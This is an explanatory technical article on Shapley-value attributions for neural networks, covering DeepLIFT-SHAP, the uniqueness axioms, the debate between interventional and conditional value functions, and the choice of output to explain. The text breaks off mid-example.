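# Explaining neural network outputs with Shapley values: DeepLIFT-SHAP, local accuracy and the choice of baseline

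## What a Shapley attribution of a network's output is

A feature attribution divides a model's output on a single input among the input's features, such as the pixels of an image, the letters of a DNA sequence or the entries on a loan application. Each feature gets one number. A Shapley attribution calculates these numbers using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for splitting a group's earnings among its members. Exact Shapley values take too much computation for all but inputs with few features. DeepLIFT-SHAP approximates them for neural networks, using one fast backward pass through the network for each input it compares with the one being explained.

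A network that sorts photographs into classes computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a final softmax step turns the logits into probabilities. If a photograph has a high "ostrich" logit, we may want to know which pixels account for it. Answering this requires a comparison, because a pixel can raise or lower a score only relative to some other value it might have had. Shapley-style methods therefore compare the image with a baseline, another input such as an all-black picture, and divide the difference between the two outputs among the pixels.

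Explaining one prediction is a different task from explaining a whole model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give an example from the Titanic's passenger list. A simple probabilistic classifier estimated one passenger's chance of survival at 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Only being female raised the estimate, while travelling third class lowered it and being an adult lowered it slightly. The explanation of the same classifier's prediction for a man in first class would be quite different.

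A global attribution measures how much each feature matters across an entire data set. In a linear model, local and global attributions are closely related because one vector of coefficients describes how every feature acts on every input. A deep network has no such vector, and Lundberg and Lee (2016) argue in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* that the relationships between features and output are easier to describe for a single sample. Many local attributions viewed together can still show how the model behaves across the data set. Lundberg and Lee did this for a model of 2,000 decision trees trained on census records and found that marital status was its most powerful predictor of a high income.

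A local attribution method can hide one feature at a time and record how much the output changes, but this fails when features duplicate one another. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the problem with the logical expression 1 OR 1, whose result is 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so the method gives both values a score of zero, even though together they determine the result. Avoiding this error requires checking the output when both values are missing, and in general when any group of features is missing.

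### Players, coalitions and marginal contributions

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$. A coalition $S$ is any subset of the players, and $v(S)$ is the amount it can earn by itself, with $v(\emptyset)=0$ for the empty coalition. When player $i$ joins $S$, the earnings change by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, which is called the player's marginal contribution to $S$. It usually depends on which players are already in $S$.

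The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it by a random process: the players line up in random order, with all orders equally likely, and each player's value is the expected marginal contribution to the players ahead in the line. Writing $P_i(O)$ for the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $O$, the value is

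$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\Big[v\big(P_i(O)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i(O)\big)\Big].$$

Many of these terms are equal. The marginal contribution of $i$ depends on which players came earlier, but not on how they lined up among themselves, nor on the order of those who come later. Exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders put the members of $S$ before $i$ and everyone else after. Collecting equal terms gives the subset form of the same quantity:

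$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big].$$

Under these weights, the number of players already present when $i$ arrives is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $n-1$, and all coalitions of a given size are equally likely.

The expression 1 OR 1 can be treated as a game in which the two input values are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the rise in the expected result once the values in $S$ are known, where each unknown value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. With nothing known, the expected result is 3/4. A single known 1 makes the result certain to be 1, so whichever value is revealed first contributes 1/4 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each value gets 1/8, and the two shares add up to the total rise of 1/4.

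### A prize among three men

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use a slightly larger game. Three men answer quiz questions and jointly win as many dollars as the best score among them. Call them A, B and C, with scores of 5, 4 and 0. The prize is 5 dollars, and the value of any coalition is the highest score in it. There are six orders in which the men could arrive:

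| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Share (total ÷ 6) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the third row, for example, B joins first and brings the prize to 4, and A then raises it to 5. The subset form gives the same share for A with four terms instead of six. A adds 5 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 1 to B alone (1/6), 5 to C alone (1/6) and 1 to B and C together (1/3), for a weighted sum of 3.

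The answer also follows without a formula. Either A or B could have won the first 4 dollars, so they split them. Only A could have won the fifth, so A keeps it. Cruder rules fail to divide the prize exactly. Crediting each man with what the full group would lose without him gives A 1 dollar and the others nothing, which leaves 4 dollars unexplained. Paying each man what he could have won alone would require 9 dollars, which is more than the prize of 5.

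Lundberg and Lee put this story to 52 people recruited online and asked them to divide the credit. For this story and a second one, about a sickness score that depended on two symptoms, the answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the competing methods. This is some evidence that the rule matches common ideas of a fair split, but weaker evidence about explanation, since a fair division of a prize need not be a good account of a network's computation. The game does resemble a step in many image classifiers, which contain max-pooling layers that pass on only the largest of a group of neighbouring activations.

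### Pixels as players

To treat an image classifier as a game, let the pixels be the players and the logit of one class the payout. The awkward part is the absent pixel. A network built for 784 pixel values cannot run on 300 of them, so something has to stand in for the missing ones. In DeepLIFT-SHAP an absent pixel takes its value from the baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, describe the result as a spliced sample: the pixels in the coalition $S$ come from the explained image $x$, and all the others from the baseline $b$. With $f$ for the logit, the value function is

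$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{N\setminus S})-f(b).$$

Subtracting $f(b)$ gives the empty coalition a value of zero, as the definition of a game requires. Suppose that the logit for "eight" is 9 on a handwritten digit and 2 on an all-black baseline. The pixels' Shapley values then add up to exactly 7, the difference between the two logits. Researchers call this property local accuracy, efficiency, completeness or summation-to-delta. Individual Shapley values can be negative. In the prize game, no player could lower the best score by joining, but a stroke that makes an eight look more like a three can lower the logit for "eight" in most of the coalitions it joins.

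When there are several baselines, one computes the attributions against each one and averages them. The averaged attributions then add up to the network's output on the image minus its average output over the baselines.

The formula determines the shares only after someone chooses a value function, and filling in absent features from a baseline is one choice among several. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged the output over all possible values of the absent features, treating each combination as equally likely. In earlier work they had retrained the classifier without those features. Another option is to average over the absent features' values, weighted by how likely they are given the features present. Each choice defines a different game, so two people can correctly apply the same formula to the same network and photograph and get different numbers.

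### Why exact values are out of reach

A set of $n$ players has $2^n$ coalitions, including the empty one. The Shapley formula gives every coalition's value a nonzero weight in every player's share. If the network is an arbitrary function, none of these values can be inferred from the others, so computing the shares exactly against one baseline takes $2^n$ evaluations of the network.

That is 8 for the three men and about a million for 20 features, which a computer can manage. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and $2^{784}$ is roughly $10^{236}$. No increase in computing speed will help with a number that large, and using more baselines multiplies it.

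There are two ways to avoid averaging over every order. The first, used by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, is to draw some orders at random and average the marginal contributions over those. One random order of 784 pixels takes 785 evaluations and gives one marginal contribution per pixel. The estimates are noisy, and reducing the noise takes many more orders. The second is to use what is known about the function. If the output is a weighted sum of the features, a feature's marginal contribution in every coalition is its weight times its difference from the baseline, so the Shapley value needs no averaging. For the maximum of $n$ numbers, Lundberg and Lee (2017) give a method whose running time grows as $n^2$. Simple pieces like these make up most of a deep network. DeepLIFT-SHAP handles the pieces separately and chains the results together, which is fast but, in general, only approximately right.

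### Where the methods and their names come from

The rule is much older than its use on neural networks. In *A value for n-person games*, Shapley (1953) set out to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player, and showed that three axioms determine this value uniquely. Statisticians later used it to rank the variables of regression models. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper with introducing its use for single predictions.

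*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepLIFT without reference to game theory. The method runs a network on both the input and a baseline, records how far each unit's activation differs between the two, and passes those differences back to the features layer by layer. The paper proposed it as a replacement for the gradient-style methods then in use, which score features using the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. A saliency map shows the derivative itself, gradient×input multiplies it by the feature's value, and integrated gradients averages it along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies by the feature's change. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change in a feature, whereas a Shapley value averages the effects of fully replacing the feature's baseline value with its actual one.

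Later in 2016, Lundberg and Lee noticed that DeepLIFT's scores are the Shapley values of a linearised version of the network. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents the next version of the method, describes DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of the Shapley values. It adds a new rule for nonlinear units, RevealCancel, to make the approximation closer. The older rule is called Rescale.

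Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper introduced the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and a method called Deep SHAP, which used the mean of the inputs as its single baseline. This is harmless for a linear network, but for other networks the output on the average input generally differs from the average of the outputs. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) describe the mean baseline as a problem in the original formulation and fix it. They prove that the Shapley values for a set of baselines are the average of the values computed against each baseline separately. Shrikumar and colleagues had already averaged over several baselines in their work on DNA, but for practical reasons and without this proof. The 2021 paper keeps the average and extends the method to chains of different models, such as a network whose output feeds a set of decision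 trees.

The names are still inconsistent. "Deep SHAP", with a space, is the 2017 method with its mean baseline, while "DeepSHAP" in the later papers means the average over a distribution of baselines. DeepLIFT-SHAP is the most descriptive name for that average. Captum, a library for PyTorch, has a class called *DeepLiftShap* that computes DeepLIFT scores against each baseline and averages them. The corresponding class in shap, the library that Lundberg began alongside the SHAP papers, is DeepExplainer, which also takes a set of background samples instead of the mean input. The spelling in genomics is "DeepLIFT/SHAP", which tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* uses for scores averaged over randomly shuffled copies of a DNA sequence. Programs that use the same name may still calculate scores differently. Captum's *Attribution algorithms* page lists support for the Rescale rule only, and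 a program that applied RevealCancel could return different scores for the same network, image and baselines.

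## What the axioms guarantee, and what they leave to the user

Users of all these programs can point to the same theorem: the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements, called axioms. An axiom here is a condition on a rule $\phi$ that takes any value function $v$ with $v(\emptyset)=0$ and returns a share $\phi_i(v)$ for every player $i$. The usual modern list has four. (Shapley's own list had three, because one of them combined efficiency with the dummy axiom.)

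- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players earn together, $\sum_i\phi_i(v)=v(N)$.
- Symmetry: interchangeable players get equal shares. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.
- Linearity: for any games $v$ and $w$ on the same players and any numbers $a$ and $b$, $\phi_i(av+bw)=a\,\phi_i(v)+b\,\phi_i(w)$.

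In the prize game, efficiency makes the shares add up to 5 dollars, and the dummy axiom gives nothing to C, who adds nothing to any coalition. In the 1 OR 1 game, symmetry gives the two values equal shares. Linearity concerns several games at once. If a logit is the sum of the outputs of two subnetworks, a pixel's score for the logit must be the sum of its scores for the two parts. Linearity is less obviously about fairness than the other three axioms, but the uniqueness proof depends on it.

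### Why only one rule fits

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the standard proof, which begins with games so simple that the axioms alone determine each player's share. For a coalition $T$, the game $u_T(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains every member of $T$, and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are dummies and get nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is $1/|T|$. If the payout is $c$ instead of 1, each member gets $c/|T|$.

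Every game is a sum of such simple games, $v=\sum_T c_T\,u_T$. To find the coefficients, work upwards from the smallest coalitions. For a single player, $c_{\{i\}}=v(\{i\})$. For a larger coalition, $c_T$ is whatever $v(T)$ contains beyond the coefficients of the smaller coalitions inside $T$. Linearity then settles every share:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

At most one rule can therefore satisfy the axioms. The average over random orders satisfies all four, so it must be that rule.

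The prize game has three nonzero coefficients: 5 for A alone, 4 for B alone and −4 for A and B together. The negative term corrects a double count, since A and B cannot both win the first 4 dollars. Splitting each term equally among the players it covers gives A 5 − 2 = 3 dollars and B 4 − 2 = 2 dollars, as before.

The theorem is appealing because only the Shapley value satisfies all the axioms, so anyone who accepts them has no other rule to consider. The Banzhaf value, for example, averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition, and it breaks efficiency. If three players earn 1 together and nothing otherwise, each contributes in only one of the four coalitions they might join, so each gets 1/4. The shares add up to 3/4 instead of the 1 that efficiency requires.

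A drawback of linearity is that very different games can have the same Shapley values. Suppose any one or two players earn 10, but all three together earn nothing. By symmetry and efficiency, each player's Shapley value is zero. Adding this game to the prize game therefore leaves the shares at 3, 2 and 0, although A alone would now earn 15. This matters when people use attributions to decide which features to add first so that the output rises as early as possible. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that, with three or more players, one can alter any game so that its best orders change while every Shapley value stays the same, so Shapley values alone cannot identify the best order.

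### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

Lundberg and Lee arrived at the Shapley value from a different list. They think of an explanation as a small model of its own, a weighted sum of on/off switches:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i,\qquad z_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $z_i=1$ means that feature $i$ is present, and $\phi_0$ is the output when all features are absent. Local accuracy, which is the efficiency axiom, requires $g$ to equal the real model's output when every feature of the explained input is present. Missingness gives a score of zero to any feature missing from the explained input. With a baseline, a pixel counts as missing if it has the same value in the image and the baseline. Every method that Lundberg and Lee reviewed already satisfied missingness, and they included it mainly to carry the game theory over to explanations.

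Consistency compares two models, with value functions $v$ and $v'$. If

$$v'(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S)\;\ge\;v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\quad\text{for every }S,$$

then $\phi_i(v')\ge\phi_i(v)$. Suppose an engineer changes a network so that a certain pixel adds more to the "eight" logit in every coalition. A method that then lowered the pixel's score would be inconsistent.

This property comes from game theory, where it is called strong monotonicity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, proved that only the Shapley value combines it with efficiency and symmetry, and the theorem appeared in a journal in 1985. Strong monotonicity implies that a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions, and the dummy axiom follows from this. In a game where no coalition earns anything, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A dummy in any other game also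 has marginal contributions that are all zero, so it gets zero too.

Linearity takes more work to derive. Young also writes each game as a sum of terms, each based on a simple game for one coalition, and argues by induction on the number of terms. If a player is outside one of the coalitions, deleting that coalition's term leaves the player's marginal contributions unchanged, so the shorter sum already determines the player's share. Players who belong to all the coalitions are interchangeable and split the remainder equally. Young's list thus replaces two of the four axioms, dummy and linearity, with one.

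Lundberg and Lee also dropped symmetry, claiming that it was redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that it is not. For example, a model might multiply three features, each equal to 1 in the explained input and almost always 0 elsewhere. A method that adds the features in one fixed order and scores each by its marginal contribution gives essentially all the credit to the last feature and none to the other two, whereas the Shapley value divides it equally. Yet the fixed-order method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. The thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a corrected theorem that adds a form of symmetry to these axioms. Sarpong and Commey still repeat the uncorrected version in their survey.

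With the repair, a weaker form of Lundberg and Lee's main conclusion holds. For a given value function, an additive method whose attributions differ from the Shapley values must violate at least one of local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry. They give the example of LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input and, with its usual weights, can violate local accuracy or consistency.

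Their user study adds little support for this list. Alongside the prize game, they told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. The participants divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Lundberg and Lee reported only the most common answer to each story, not how many people gave it. The sickness story is also a weak test, because any rule with efficiency and symmetry gives each symptom 1. The participants knew the complete rule for two or three inputs, so their answers show how people share credit in a system they understand. Someone explaining a network with 784 inputs doesn't have that understanding.

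### Three value functions

The uniqueness theorem applies to $v$, which the user has to build from the network $f$. Users commonly do this in one of three ways, and in each case they also subtract the value of the empty coalition.

| Value function | Output for coalition $S$ | What replaces the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | Values that are likely given the features present |
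| Interventional | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})]$ | Values drawn from the data, whatever the features present |
| Single-baseline | $f(x_S,b_{N\setminus S})$ | Values from one baseline $b$ |

The conditional version is also called "observational" or "on-manifold", and the interventional version is also called "marginal" or "off-manifold". The two agree when the features are statistically independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. They then approximated it with the interventional version by assuming independence, and then with a single mean baseline by also assuming a linear model.

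Sundararajan and Najmi show how much can depend on this decision. Their model has two inputs but uses only the second, which it squares. The data contain three kinds of case, the first of them extremely rare:

| Probability | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output $x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The input to explain is (5, 5). With $\epsilon$ close to zero, the average output is 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the two features. Under the conditional value function, knowing that $x_1=5$ is enough to identify the first row, where the output is 25. The same is true of knowing that $x_2=5$. Whichever feature comes first in the order is therefore credited with all 22.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25. So $x_1$ receives half the credit even though the model never uses it. The interventional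 value function sets $x_1$ to 5 and lets $x_2$ vary, so the average output stays at 2.5. As a result, $x_1$ gets zero and $x_2$ gets all 22.5.

Both calculations satisfy the dummy axiom. The model's output does not depend on the first feature, but that feature is not a dummy in the conditional game, because knowing its value changes the expected output. The axioms hold for the game in both cases, but whether they hold for the model depends on how the user builds the game.

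The same table illustrates a dispute about linearity. For the model $x_2^2+x_1$, the conditional values are 13.25 for each feature. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a failure of linearity, since $x_2$ gets 22.5 for the term $x_2^2$ when it is the only player, and nothing for the term $x_1$. But if both features are players in both terms, each gets 11.25 from $x_2^2$ and 2 from $x_1$, which adds up to 13.25. Conditional values are linear as long as the list of players stays the same. Adding an unused feature to the list does change them, which can surprise a user who expects such a feature to make no difference.

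Sundararajan and Najmi found similar problems in real data. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional Shapley values calculated from the training data still gave credit to the other seven. With a tiny amount of added noise, all ten features would get identical scores, because every value would be unique and any one of them would identify the patient. The identical scores come from estimating conditional averages from exact matches. Averaging over similar patients avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

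Their remedy is to state the axioms for $f$ itself. With a single baseline, they recover a uniqueness theorem by adding two requirements. A change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not alter a feature's score, and if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Replacing the second requirement with a different one makes integrated gradients the unique method instead. The theorem still takes the baseline as given.

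*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) goes further, arguing that the classical axioms provide little justification for explaining models at all. They govern only how to combine the marginal contributions, and no way of combining them can make up for a badly chosen value function. On this view, most of SHAP's appeal comes from efficiency, which many other rules also satisfy. The criticism is too strong when a user has good reasons for a particular value function, because the axioms then exclude other ways of combining the contributions. But the choice of value function still matters more than the choice of rule.

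### The case for interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional value function is the correct one, and that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was better than the quantity it was meant to approximate. They treat the model as a device whose inputs cause its output. To measure what some inputs do, one sets them by hand and lets the others vary as they normally would. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value set by intervention,

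$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})].$$

Observing an input, unlike setting it, also gives information about the other inputs. The conditional value function mixes this information with the effect of the input itself.

Features can affect one another in the world, as a person's weight affects their blood pressure. Janzing and colleagues address this problem by distinguishing the features of the real object from the numbers entered into the model. Entering a different weight does not change the blood pressure entered. One can therefore calculate the effect of an intervention on the model's inputs without knowing how the real features affect one another, but the result describes only the model.

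Janzing and colleagues also reject Sundararajan and Najmi's complaint about symmetry. If a model adds two features and both equal 2, they can get different scores when their averages in the data differ. Janzing and colleagues think this is reasonable, because the value farther from its average contributes more to the output's departure from the average. Similarly, DeepLIFT-SHAP can give different scores to two pixels with equal values and equal roles if their values differ in the baselines.

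### The case for conditional values

Defenders of conditional values object that interventional methods run the model on unrealistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten digit, a coalition of its pixels, and five images in which pixels from other digits fill in the rest. None of the five looks like a digit. A network isn't trained on such images, so its outputs on them may be arbitrary, and interventional Shapley values average over many of these outputs.

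To test whether this matters, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features lay near the same value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five lay near the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. They reasoned that a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to the first five features. Interventional explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. Interventional explanations did worse because they splice points near 0 with points near 1, which creates new outliers. The detector does respond to these mixtures, so the interventional scores describe the function accurately, but they partly reflect its behaviour on inputs that would never occur.

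In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then fine-tuned a copy to reduce its dependence on the input for sex. The copy made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, yet its average interventional score for sex fell to zero. The two networks had similar conditional values. Other inputs can carry the same information as sex, so a company could hide a model's bias from an auditor who looked only at interventional values.

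Sundararajan and Najmi use fairness to argue for the opposite conclusion, since an auditor looking at conditional values might think a company's model uses a feature that the company has removed. Both arguments are sound because they concern different questions. Interventional values can show whether the function responds to the input labelled "sex", but only over the inputs tested. Conditional values show how much knowing a person's sex changes the expected prediction, whether or not the model has access to it. The second question is often more important in an audit, but answering it requires a good estimate of how the features depend on one another, which for images means training another model.

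Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the application. Their first example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much more when the ranking came from interventional values. This supports their view that a rejected applicant needs an explanation of the bank's actual model, but the test favoured interventional values. For a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times its difference from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is replaced with its average.

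Chen and colleagues' second example used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. A biologist looking for candidates wants credit to spread across correlated genes, including those the model left out. For this purpose, the dummy axiom, applied to the model, is a disadvantage. They also found that a different linear model, which spreads weight over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

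Recent papers still disagree about whether interventional or conditional values are standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional view as dominant in recent work and in the most widely used software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of popular implementations use it by default. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values the standard. Because "SHAP values" can mean either, anyone who publishes them should state which value function they used.

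### What DeepLIFT-SHAP keeps

DeepLIFT-SHAP fills in absent pixels from its baselines regardless of the other pixels' values, so it approximates interventional Shapley values. The approximation still satisfies local accuracy, which Chen and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper on DeepSHAP by working backwards through the layers. If the contributions at one layer add up to the change in the output, and each unit passes its whole contribution to the units that feed it, the contributions at the layer below have the same total. This holds for every baseline and therefore for the average over baselines. Missingness also holds for a single baseline, because a feature's score is its multiplier times its difference from the baseline, and that difference is zero for an unchanged pixel.

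DeepLIFT-SHAP keeps local accuracy but loses the other guarantees of exact Shapley values. One of these is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output on every input receive the same attributions. Exact Shapley values have this property because they depend only on outputs. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem using the product $x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. If a network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, a layer-by-layer calculation gives half the credit to $x_3$ and a quarter each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets half and the other two get a quarter each. The exact Shapley values are a third each in both cases.

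Symmetry fails in this example because the features play identical roles in the function but get different scores. Consistency also fails, because the marginal contributions of $x_1$ are the same in both networks but its score doubles. The dummy axiom can fail too. If a larger network subtracts the second product from the first, its output is always zero and no feature matters, but the layer-by-layer scores are −1/4 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 1/4 for $x_3$. These sum to zero, as local accuracy requires, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

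Real image networks consist mostly of weighted sums and simple nonlinear units, not products, but the same trouble arises there. Consider two tiny networks built with ReLU, a unit that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1),\qquad f'=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Both $f$ and $f'$ output 0 on the baseline, 1 with only $x_1$ present, 0 with only $x_2$ present and 2 with both. They therefore define the same game, with exact Shapley values of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in a ReLU's output among the features in proportion to their contributions to the change in its input. This gives 4/3 and 2/3 for $f$, but the exact values for $f'$. The score of $x_2$ differs between the networks even though its marginal contributions are the same, which violates consistency.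 The network $f$ is also a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's statement that DeepSHAP is exact for linear and ReLU layers with one baseline. Chen and colleagues prove exactness only when every component is linear.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace DeepLIFT's failure of implementation invariance to its use of finite differences. The chain rule guarantees that a derivative is the same however the calculation is broken into steps, but finite differences have no such rule in general. The problem arises when several inputs feed one unit and the method has to split the unit's change among them. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) examines the effect on duplicated features. DeepLIFT does not in general give them equal scores, because its multipliers depend on the weights and paths that connect each feature to the output. Two pixels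 with the same information can therefore appear to differ in importance because of how training happened to distribute the weights.

Lundberg and Lee built Deep SHAP partly to gain the consistency that DeepLIFT lacked, but using Shapley values inside each component does not guarantee consistency for the whole network. In the 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSHAP does not guarantee axioms such as implementation invariance. They recommend it for debugging and for finding scientific leads for further study, especially when a model is very large. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact axiomatic method to completion where feasible, or using a model simple enough to interpret directly.

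## Choosing the output and the features, and using local accuracy

Before running DeepLIFT-SHAP or any of its alternatives, a user has to choose a single number for the method to divide among the input features. For an image classifier, this could be a class's logit, its probability, the difference between two classes' logits, or the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. Other networks have no obvious single number. BPNet, which predicts where proteins bind to DNA, outputs a profile of 1,000 values, one for each position. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* reduces the profile to one number by multiplying each position's logit by its probability and adding up the results.

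### Logits, probabilities and margins

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the layer before the softmax, because a probability can hardly rise once it is close to 1. In their example, the logit is $x_1+x_2$, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. Both features are 0 in the baseline, so the baseline probability is 0.5. If $x_1=50$ and $x_2=0$, the probability is almost exactly 1 and $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5. If both features are 100, the probability is still almost 1 and each feature gets 0.25, so the score of $x_1$ halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles.

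This mainly distorts comparisons between images. With a sigmoid output and one baseline, the Rescale rule turns logit scores into probability scores by multiplying them all by the same factor, the change in the probability divided by the change in the logit, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. With several baselines, the factor varies from baseline to baseline. If the logit is 10 on the image, the factor is 0.05 for a baseline with a logit of 0 but only about 0.00015 for a baseline with a logit of 8, so the second baseline has almost no influence on the average.

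Probabilities do have the advantage that non-technical colleagues often find them easier to understand, as Chen and colleagues point out. Some users may also explain probabilities by accident, by copying the example in Captum's *deep lift shap* with a network that, like the one in the example, returns class probabilities.

A single logit has a weakness of its own. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a pixel that adds 3 to every class's logit changes no probability, yet it gets a score of 3 for every class. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the pixel's average score over all classes. When the question concerns two particular classes, it is simpler to subtract one class's map from the other's. If $z_c$ and $z_d$ are the logits of classes $c$ and $d$, their probabilities satisfy

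$$\log\frac{p_c}{p_d}=z_c-z_d,$$

so the difference between the logits, or margin, is the log-odds of one class against the other. For exact Shapley values, the linearity axiom makes the map for the margin equal to the difference between the two maps. The same holds for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Its multipliers below the last layer do not depend on the class, and each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. Both maps must use the same baselines, or the subtraction will mix differences between baselines with differences between classes.

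Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog a "dog" logit of 12 and a "wolf" logit of 9, compared with 2 and 1 on the baseline. After adding up the pixel scores in three regions, we might find:

| | Dog logit | Wolf logit | Dog minus wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Head | +7 | +7 | 0 |
| Collar | +4 | −1 | +5 |
| Grass | −1 | +2 | −3 |
| Photograph | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The head accounts for most of the rise in the dog logit, but it raises the wolf logit just as much. The collar separates the two classes. Someone who wants to know why the network chose "dog" over "wolf" needs the last column, because the first could badly mislead them.

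Shrikumar and colleagues used margins in this way on handwritten digits. To turn an eight into a three or a six, they ranked the pixels by their score for "eight" minus their score for the target digit, then erased up to 157 of the 784 pixels. They measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits, which is the quantity that the difference in scores explains. Erasing the pixels selected using DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule changed the log-odds more than erasing those selected using gradient-based methods.

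### Explaining the loss

Attributions for the loss can help locate the cause of a model's mistakes. They require the correct label, and a positive score means a feature made the prediction worse. Chen and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to predict mortality from American health surveys from 1999 to 2008, and tested it on surveys from 2009 to 2014. In the 2011 to 2014 surveys, they converted people's weights from kilograms to pounds to imitate a data provider's careless mistake.

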